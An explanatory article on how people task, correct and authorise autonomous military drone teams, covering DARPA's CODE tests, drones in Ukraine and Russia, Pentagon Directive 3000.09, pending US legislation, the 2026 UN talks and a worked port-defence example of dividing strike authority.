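# Human command of autonomous drone teams: correcting the drones and authorising what they do

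## What does it mean to command a team of autonomous drones?

A drone team is a group of uncrewed aircraft that share a task and coordinate with one another. Onboard software does most of the flying, so one person or a small crew can direct several aircraft at once. People usually call the team a swarm when it has many drones that mostly follow local rules, such as keeping a fixed distance from their neighbours. The commander sets the mission and its limits, and holds or delegates the authority to use force. The operator sits at the controls, supervises the drones and passes orders to them. In a small unit, one person may do both jobs.

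### From several people per aircraft to several aircraft per person

In 2015, most American uncrewed aircraft required constant control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts, according to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015). DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, was then looking for participants in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). A denied environment is one in which an enemy blocks radio links or satellite navigation. The agency wanted software that engineers could add to existing aircraft so that one person could command six or more. Under the plan, the aircraft would continually assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend the team's next action to a supervisor, who would approve the recommendation, reject it, or direct the team to collect more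 data.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes the three weeks of tests in Arizona that followed. A mission commander gave objectives to as many as six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, all standing in for strike aircraft. The team then navigated, searched, and located and engaged targets behind a simulated air defence, including targets that appeared without warning. When communications failed, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan without live human direction. Previously, according to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost its link returned to its last programmed mission, and procedures called for at least one operator per aircraft. The tests are good evidence that software can keep a team working together, but weaker evidence of how well one commander can keep up, since most of the aircraft were simulated and DARPA's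 announcement gives no measure of the commander's performance.

Ukraine has since begun using the idea in combat because it is short of soldiers. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that in a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, one operator commands a whole raid by five bomber drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo version. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. They take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and flies by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month, although it does not say what else changed then.

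### A port and twelve drones

Suppose one operator supervises twelve drones that guard a port against intruding drones. Before the watch begins, the commander sets the rules and draws the boundary of the guarded area. Inside that boundary, the drones need no approval to spread out, search for unknown aircraft and follow any they find, but a person must approve any strike on an intruder.

The difference exists because an unknown drone over a harbour might be carrying explosives towards a fuel tank, or it might belong to a surveyor who has strayed over the boundary. A strike also drops wreckage on whatever lies below. For most of the watch, the operator looks at a map with twelve symbols and at video from individual drones. The work becomes hard when several unknown aircraft arrive together, because the operator receives requests to strike while still overseeing the drones that are searching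 and following.

### Autonomy differs by function

A drone can work alone in one function and depend on a person in another. Engineers automated flying early, with autopilots that hold height and speed. Navigating, which means getting to a place, has become harder in war because jamming blocks satellite positioning. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate of drone strikes at about 10 to 20 percent when a person steers all the way and around 70 to 80 percent with autonomous navigation, though success in this case means hitting somewhere near the target rather than a chosen point on it.

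Searching an area and sharing out tasks both depend on navigation. In the port, the software has to divide the harbour into sectors, and when one drone leaves its sector to follow an intruder, others have to cover it. This kind of coordination has developed more slowly than solo flight. The CODE aircraft managed it in tests in 2018, but CSIS found that Ukrainian swarming was still at the stage of small experiments in early 2025.

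Software recognises an object by comparing the camera's image with patterns it has learned from earlier images. In Ukraine the range at which this works grew from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. Opponents change their camouflage and decoys, so developers have to keep training the software on new images. Once the software has labelled an object, for example as a "small quadcopter", selecting it as a target means choosing to attack that particular aircraft. That choice depends on facts the camera may not capture, such as who owns the aircraft and who is standing underneath it.

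The unevenness is partly technical. Engineers can train and test software far more easily for a narrow task with a clear right answer than for a situation nobody foresaw. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reported in 2025 that drones with machine learning could home in on a target and lock on to it, but generally still relied on an operator to identify the target or to retrain the software for unfamiliar surroundings. The unevenness also reflects the consequences of error, since a drone on a bad route can turn round but a strike cannot be undone. Ukrainian firms also sell the functions as separate modules (compact chips with software and sometimes a camera), so a unit can buy navigation without target selection.

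Target selection by machine is nonetheless no longer hypothetical. CSIS wrote in 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. A year later, its report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had likely fielded it in a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found no parts through which an operator could control them, but enough computing power to run recognition software. In the air, the drones appeared to choose targets independently and coordinate using visual markings. CSIS calls this "functional independence", but not comprehensive autonomy. In December 2026, Kryzhanivska reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using guidance systems that run on a computer costing about $100.

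The evidence for a similar Ukrainian case is thinner. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link in a test around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the final decision. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even without that case, the Russian drones show that software able to strike without approval already exists. The port's drones wait for approval before a strike because their commander requires it. Software that doesn't wait may choose targets badly. CSIS notes that Russia kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties.

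### Tasking, correcting and authorising

Once the drones fly and search by themselves, the people in charge have three jobs left. The first is tasking, which means stating what the team is to achieve, where, and within what limits. In the port, tasking covers the boundary, the description of an intruder, any places the drones must avoid, and the list of actions that need approval. Much of what happens on a watch follows from these choices, including events the operator never looks at.

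A correction is an order that changes what drones are already doing, from a new route to a full stop. If four drones chase the same intruder and leave the harbour mouth uncovered, the operator sends two of them back. An authorisation is a person's permission for a stated action, with a stated scope and duration. If one of the drones is following an aircraft that is heading for a tanker, and a request to strike appears on the screen, the operator can approve a strike on that aircraft for as long as it stays over open water.

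Correcting a drone and authorising it to strike are different acts, though they are easy to confuse because both reach the drone as messages from the same console. They differ most when the operator does nothing. A drone carries on with what it was doing unless the operator corrects it, but it holds its fire until the operator authorises a strike, at least under the port's rules. Neither act implies the other, so moving a drone closer to an intruder does not permit it to strike, and refusing a strike does not call off the pursuit.

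Designers of such systems use much the same division. In *CODE*, DARPA's summary of the programme, the supervisor approves or disapproves team actions and directs any changes to the mission. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's control software for high-risk operations, tried on simulated teams of 200 aircraft. Its human supervisor "sets intent and constraints, approves consequential actions, retains override". Both sources describe designs, and only measurement can show whether a person can perform all three acts well for many aircraft at once.

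### Supervisory control and the loop

The theory behind this division is supervisory control, which Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed in the 1970s while working on remotely operated undersea machines. A computer on the machine handles the work for short periods and in restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over. For example, a person could teach the mechanical arm in Sheridan's laboratory to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, then start the routine with a button and regain control by pulling the stick or pressing stop.

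Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Planning and programming correspond to tasking, and intervening to correcting. The operator monitors and diagnoses to find out when a correction is due. Authorising is not listed separately in Sheridan's breakdown, which covers automation in general, from factories to hospitals. It becomes a separate act when a single step is so grave that someone must agree to it beforehand.

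The word "loop" comes from control engineering. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a goal, an actuator makes a change, and the sensor measures the result. Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control extends the loop to a person, who receives information from the machine and sends instructions back.

Military writers used the word differently. A 2009 U.S. Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The loop here is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how a fighter reaches a decision. The plan called for commanders to set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. People would still be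 able to override the aircraft at any moment.

The definitions now in common use follow *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select a target and use force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. (US policy has its own legal categories, and Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop weapon to what the Pentagon calls a human-supervised one.) The operator of the port's drones is on the loop when they search and follow, and in the loop when they strike.

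### What the loop terms leave out

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*, a title that plays on "greenwashing", that such phrases reassure people without informing them. They point out that "on the loop" usually means a person could intervene but does not have to, and that it conveys little about the actual control or oversight. They trace the problem to a confusion between information and control. Someone who keeps a friend "in the loop" is passing on news and expects no action, whereas a control loop exists so that somebody, or something, will act.

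Wilson and colleagues mainly criticise software that makes or recommends decisions about people, in fields such as healthcare and finance. They argue that this software contains no loop to begin with, but accept that a remotely supervised robot has a real one, with sensor data coming out and instructions going back in. A drone team is a robot system of that kind, so their claim that there is no loop does not apply to steering and stopping drones, but their points about information and control do. One port operator might have clear video from every drone and a stop order that takes effect within a second, while another might have only dots on a map and a radio link that fades whenever a drone passes behind the cranes. Both are on the loop, so to tell them apart, Wilson and colleagues want designers to state what the person can see, when that person can intervene, and whether the intervention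 has any real effect.

The objection has a precedent in the campaign literature. In 2012 Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, arguing that very limited supervision amounts to none. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but held that oversight would fail if the operator rubber-stamped each attack.

Aviation has the longest experience with this problem. Pilots have supervised advanced automation for decades, and Barshi writes that they still struggle to move from "on the loop" to "in the loop" in time. The worst case is automation that fails silently, because the supervisor then gets no signal to step in. If all twelve drones look normal on a port operator's map, the operator has no particular reason to check the one that has begun to follow a police helicopter.

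## What must a person decide under current military rules?

The port's commander requires a person to approve every strike, but a military's general rules may not. A strict rule requires a human in the loop for each use of force, and a looser one requires only a human on the loop. The least demanding kind requires only judgment before launch, when a commander decides that a certain weapon suits a certain place and enemy, sets its limits and releases it. The difference is large for an operator with twelve drones, who must attend to every request if each strike needs approval, but to none after launch if the rule requires only prior judgment.

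### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. They apply to armed systems, from guided missiles to drones, but not to unarmed aircraft, mines or cyber weapons. The department sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, meaning identifies the particular object or group to attack.

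A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank them, control when the weapon fires and steer it to the target. Missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker turns on.

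An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself after someone switches it on. The department counts operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, because they too can attack without an operator's approval, though the operator can stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

These classes resemble the loop terms, except that selecting a target is not quite the same as approving a strike. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, so one decision can cover several strikes, each timed by the software. A type of target does not count as a specific group. If the port's operator selects the four aircraft now crossing the harbour mouth, the drones that attack them are working as semi-autonomous weapons. The same drones are working as autonomous weapons if the operator tells them to attack any quadcopter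 that crosses the boundary, because the software then determines which aircraft fit the description.

Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Tan wants the department to update its definitions rather than replace them.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

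The directive's central rule is that developers must design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's glossary does not define the phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has never had a clear definition.

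The wording allows a commander to exercise this judgment well before an attack, without ever seeing the target. For example, a commander might study the area, the enemy and the weapon's test record, then launch drones with orders to attack anything that fits a given description for the next hour. The commander has used judgment over the use of force, even though nobody looks at the individual targets. Whether that level of judgment is "appropriate" is debatable, but the directive contains no rule against it.

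The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without human approval, and the department has a procedure for developing and fielding such weapons. The directive does not always require a human on the loop either, because operator-supervised weapons are only one of the kinds that officials can approve.

The rules require testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get further input from the operator. This requirement is also relevant when a radio link is lost. The controls must show trained operators the system's status, which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. They must also come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

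The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, add that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. That comes close to a general requirement for a human on the loop, but the principle does not specify who must be able to stop the system or how quickly. A stop order that takes effect only after several strikes might satisfy the principle, but not the definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which requires that the operator can act before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive also sets no limit on how many weapons one operator may supervise.

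In its definition of failure, the department explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding risk by never attacking.

### Who owes what

Everyone who authorises the use of such a weapon, directs its use or operates it must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive does not divide this duty between commander and operator, and it leaves who pays or stands trial after an accident to other law.

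The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment and use a weapon with care. They must also periodically review whether operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or field, must use each weapon in line with its design, its testing and its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

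This last duty matters for a drone team because a single software setting may be the only difference between the two classes. If the department fielded the port's drones as semi-autonomous weapons, a commander who found the approval requests too numerous could not let the drones choose their own targets without separate senior approval, unless one of the directive's exemptions applied.

### The senior review

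Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Both approvals require the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

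In the first review, reviewers check among other things that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the developers must have shown much of this in realistic tests. They must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found in service.

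An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. It could be hard to tell when that has happened with drones whose developers keep retraining the recognition software, as those in Ukraine do. Retraining on new images of the same vehicles might fall within the old approval, but retraining on images of a new class of target probably would not.

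The department exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review, although they still have to pass the ordinary acquisition and legal checks:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks that are urgent or very numerous, provided they select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only equipment
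- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on these waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defence act.

In the review, high-level officials judge a type of weapon and its planned use. They may approve it years before any particular attack and thousands of miles from where the attack takes place.

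### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue it and called for yearly reviews after that.

The deadline fell on 3 September. No new text appears to be public as of early December, so the January 2023 wording is still the latest available. The Pentagon may have met the deadline by issuing a revision without publishing it, but any account of what changed would be guesswork.

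In the memorandum, Trump argues that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept fielding autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He therefore wants American forces to get the most advanced systems without delay, and agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. The memorandum also presents AI as a way to make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The concern about competitors has some basis, because Russia has already used the V2U, a drone that appears to choose its own targets.

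Besides speed, Trump requires that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The memorandum defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". That describes a human on the loop, who can intervene but does not have to approve each action beforehand. Trump also orders that no supplier should be able to disable or degrade a system that the forces depend on, so the power to switch it off should stay with the government. The memorandum refers to the chain of command and to "operational authorities" but does not use the phrase "human judgment", which the Pentagon could still keep in its update.

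A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026). He warned that a hurried update could weaken reviews and lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians. He also argued that American forces depend on other countries for bases and use of their airspace, and could lose that access after a serious accident. An enemy might therefore try to cause one by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target.

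Gallego asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. The directive had not yet been written when the two sides were arguing about it in June. Gallego was right that 90 days is a short time to revise a policy on weapons whose failures may appear only when an enemy is trying to cause them. But he did not show in his letter that slower reviews would catch those failures, or consider the harm to troops who have to wait for a useful weapon.

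### The Senate's attempt to write judgment into law

A Pentagon directive is policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the main safeguards into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual act that sets American defence policy. According to the Arms Control Association, most of the language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also drew on a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June, *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026).

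The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but spelled out more of what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They would receive adequate monitoring data, and the systems would record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

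The committee's draft would have moved the American rule from judgment before launch towards a legal requirement for the ability to intervene. It would not have required a person to approve each strike, but it would have banned the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also assigned realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds, a cut that would have made the testing requirement harder to meet.

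Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan for guidelines on AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force. In the port, the guidelines could cover software that ranks the intruders and recommends which to strike first, even if the operator makes the decision.

The fate of the Senate language is not yet clear. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to add robust safeguards to the act. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) have no section headed human judgment or autonomous weapons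 policy, but they do have one on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small drones, which is very close to the port's task.

Negotiators may have kept the Senate's language even though the heading is missing. Congress put an AI steering committee late in the previous year's act, in section 1535, and the judgment rules could also be in a later title. For now, the rules are best treated as a committee's proposal, not as law.

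### Britain, China and Russia

Britain's stated policy leaves the form of control open. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits on the weapon's operation that people set in advance. In some settings, a British commander could therefore satisfy the policy by exercising judgment before launch, much as an American commander could.

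China has supported a ban on a narrow class of autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features, including that no human takes part at any point in a mission and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that a person could stop would seem to fall outside that description, even if it chose every target itself. China thus treats the ability to intervene as important but does not call for a person to approve each strike.

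Russia has argued in the same talks that existing international law is enough, and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. On this view, control could consist of choosing the area and loading the mission before take-off, which may be the only control a Russian crew has over the V2U.

All three governments can therefore say they favour human control while meaning quite different things by it. Their positions are also policies, which a government can change more easily than it can leave a treaty.

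### The UN talks in 2026

Countries have mainly tried to agree on a common rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a report on autonomous weapons after the United States and Russia weakened the text, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The members met in Geneva in November for the treaty's seventh review conference.

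Many governments came to the meeting wanting a treaty. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). One proposal would have had states negotiate a protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries supported a one-year deadline.

Løvold describes how the supporters gave way in the final hours of the conference, which ran into the early morning of Saturday 21 November. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock the draft decision on the screen was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were gone by half past three. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with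 no clear content or settled legal status.

Løvold favours a treaty, and part of this account relies on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. But according to Løvold, only Russia held out in the last hours, while the United States had mostly tried to weaken the text earlier.

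The conference created no new duty for drone commanders. The existing law of war still applies to them, but the members did not agree on whether people must approve attacks, be able to stop them, or only plan them with care. Further talks also need consensus, so any state can keep a requirement it opposes out of the new instrument. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere.

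### What Washington and Beijing said in November

On 20 November, the last day of the scheduled talks in Geneva, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

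The US-China agreement on human control of military AI does not seem to be written down anywhere in public. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) noted. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

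An earlier example is firmer because it names a particular decision. After Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, the White House published a summary in which both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. By contrast, "involved in military decisions" could describe an operator who approves a strike, an officer who watches a screen, or a planner who drew the search area the day before. The two governments could both keep such a promise while running their drones in completely different ways.

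### Applying the rules to the port

Suppose the port is an American base. Under its commander's current rules, the drones are semi-autonomous weapons and need no senior review as long as they have no autonomous mode. The directive did not require the commander to choose these rules.

The commander might instead want the team to strike on its own when thirty explosive drones approach at once, with the operator watching and able to call off the strike. This is an operator-supervised weapon, and it probably fits the exemption for defending a base because the base has people in it, the targets are equipment, and the attack is urgent and involves many drones. The team could then open fire without first asking the operator and without prior approval from the three senior officials.

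The exemption fits less well on a quiet afternoon, when a single slow aircraft that might belong to a surveyor is hard to describe as an urgent attack or one made in large numbers. A police helicopter presumably would not count as equipment alone, because it has people in it. If the commander wanted the drones to attack such aircraft without approval, the weapon would need the senior review. Even where the exemption applies, the commander and operator must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, so permission to use an autonomous mode does not make every aircraft inside the boundary a lawful target.

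The commander could also ask for drones that nobody can call back after launch. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials could approve these if the drones met the other standards. Those include the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, and it is unclear how a drone that cannot be recalled would meet that standard. The Senate committee's language would rule these drones out more clearly, because operators would need a way to intervene. British policy might accept them if the commander set tight enough limits on area, time and targets. Russia's position leaves the choice to the state that owns them. China's proposed ban might cover them, but only if they also had the other features it lists.

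The port's commander requires a person to approve each strike, but none of these rules does. That requirement comes from the commander's orders or from rules of engagement set higher up. Whoever issued it can relax it, within the limits of what the department approved the drones to do. Under the general rules, the decision people cannot leave to the drones is the earlier one of whether to use this weapon here, against what, and within what limits.

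## How is authority divided among the people who run a drone team?

The Pentagon's directive requires both commanders and operators to take care but does not divide the work between them, so each unit has to do that in its own orders. The port has had only a commander and an operator so far. A day-and-night watch needs more people, and the commander has to decide which of them may give the drones a task, correct them, authorise a strike or stop one.

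### Who holds which power at the port

Before take-off, a mission planner turns the commander's instructions into sectors, routes and areas to avoid. During the watch, a sensor analyst studies the video and radar tracks and tells the operator whether an unknown aircraft looks like a surveyor's quadcopter or like something carrying explosives. To prevent a collision, a safety pilot can take manual control of a drone or order it to land. Safety pilots mostly work during tests and training, but a harbour with regular helicopter traffic might want one on every watch.

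Weapons-release authority is the power to permit a strike, and people in different jobs can hold it. Suppose a port's commander, because he or she has to sleep, lets the operator authorise strikes on uncrewed aircraft over open water. A duty officer at headquarters can authorise strikes on uncrewed aircraft over the docks, where wreckage could hit people. The commander keeps authority over all other strikes.

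| Role | Task the team | Correct drones in flight | Authorise a strike | Stop a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Yes | Yes, through the operator | Yes | Yes |
| Duty officer | Within the commander's plan | Yes, through the operator | Uncrewed aircraft over water or docks | Yes |
| Mission planner | Drafts the plan, which the commander approves | No | No | Yes |
| Operator | Within the commander's plan | Yes | Uncrewed aircraft over open water | Yes |
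| Sensor analyst | No, but can advise | No, but can ask the operator | No | Yes |
| Safety pilot | No | Only to prevent a collision | No | Yes |

In a small unit, one person may fill several of these roles, which lets the unit work with fewer people but also removes checks. If the operator is also the analyst, nobody else looks at the video before a strike.

### What a commander can delegate

Commanders can delegate only authority they have. If a higher headquarters has reserved all decisions to strike crewed aircraft for itself, the port's commander cannot delegate them to a duty officer.

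A careful delegation names the person or post, the kinds of target, the area and the period. It should also state whether the holder may pass the authority on. If the operator leaves the room and the analyst takes over the controls, the analyst does not gain the operator's authority, but software that checks only the operator's login will still accept the analyst's approval.

How far down to delegate authority depends mostly on how much time there is and who has the relevant information. The operator can respond fastest and has the best view of the intruder, but the duty officer may know that the harbour police have just launched a helicopter, or that a survey firm has a permit for the afternoon. Sending every request up to headquarters makes use of that knowledge, but the reply may come too late to stop an explosive drone.

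### Why more people can stop a strike than order one

The main reason for giving almost everyone on the watch the power to stop a strike, including people who could never order one, is that a strike made by mistake can't be undone, whereas the team can usually carry out a strike a little later if someone stops it by mistake.

Giving several people the power to stop a strike also makes it more likely that someone will catch a mistake. Suppose *n* people can each stop a strike, and each has a probability *q* of noticing that the target is a police helicopter. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With three people and an even chance each, that is 87.5 percent, against 50 percent for one person. By the same arithmetic, letting several people each authorise a strike makes a wrongful approval more likely. If a bad request went to three people, any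 of whom could approve it alone, and each wrongly approved 2 percent of such requests, nearly 6 percent would get through.

The gain is smaller in practice, because three people who look at the same blurred video tend to make the same mistake. More people will also make more mistaken stops. A mistaken stop does little harm while a slow quadcopter is a kilometre away, but there may be no time to try again when an explosive drone is seconds from a tanker. During a mass attack, a commander could reasonably take the power to stop away from the planner and the analyst and have them warn the operator by voice. The commander might also limit who can ground all twelve drones, because that, unlike calling off one strike, leaves the harbour unguarded.

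Someone must also be able to lift a stop. Lifting it restores permission to strike, so only the people who could have authorised the strike should have this power. Otherwise an analyst could call a stop and then lift it, restarting an attack that the analyst had no authority to order.

Software can also have a veto. In the control system that Grosvenor and colleagues designed, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits and can block it, however highly the learning software ranks it. A version for the port might block any strike outside the boundary. The commander would have to decide beforehand whether anyone may override the block, for example when an attacker hovers ten metres beyond the boundary.

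### Ukrainian crews

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets drones of different types work as a group. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that Swarmer has cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. Defense One suggests that future missions may need only ordinary soldiers who can outline the task, instead of highly trained pilots.

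By September 2025, one Ukrainian officer's unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, according to *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Other units had launched up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25. A typical raid therefore still had one crew member per drone, though that is far fewer people if the same raid used to take nine. RUSI, a London defence think tank, points out that one operator per drone is also the usual ratio for cheap Ukrainian drones. Some older systems need 150 to 200 people each, counting maintenance and targeting crews.

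In the raids Cherevko describes, one drone scouts, identifies the target and plots a route. The others attack, deciding among themselves which goes first and when to release their bombs. The crew does not control the order or timing, but it is less clear when somebody authorises the attack. In Cherevko's account, Kupriienko said that the operator first marks a search area and commands the drones to attack once the target is located. The operator might give that command before take-off, for the drones to carry out when they find something, or only after seeing what they have found. The operator is in the loop only in the second case.

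The Decoder, a technology news site, took Kupriienko to mean that the operator authorises an attack after the drones identify a target. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) also describes an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. Fink and Westlake develop such systems and are urging NATO to adopt them, so they have a reason to stress human control. The Decoder's reading is still the likelier one, at least as a description of the intended procedure. Not all units may follow that procedure, since Fink and Westlake write that many Ukrainian practices for judging whether information is good enough for a mission are specific to one unit or type of mission.

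A crew of three depends heavily on its planner. Fink and Westlake warn that a crew may have few chances to fix poor intelligence after the drones reach defended airspace and their links start to fail. The planner has no authority to order a strike, but if they draw the search area around the wrong trench, the operator may never get the chance to correct the mistake. It is unclear whether the navigator and planner can call off an attack. If they can't, the smaller crew has lost both the labour of the other six people and a safeguard, since some of them might have noticed an error.

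### The Ghost Bat's missile shot

On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing in Australia, shot down a target drone over the Woomera test range in South Australia. An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar and a team of controllers, authorised the shot.

In Boeing's (2025) account, the Ghost Bat, the E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places. Once the Ghost Bat was airborne, the E-7A operator took "custodianship" of it, which meant looking after its safety and overseeing the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified and tracked the target, and shared the data with the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the air force, likewise said in the Australian Department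 of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025) that the custodian in the E-7 provided the authority to "deploy, engage and fire".

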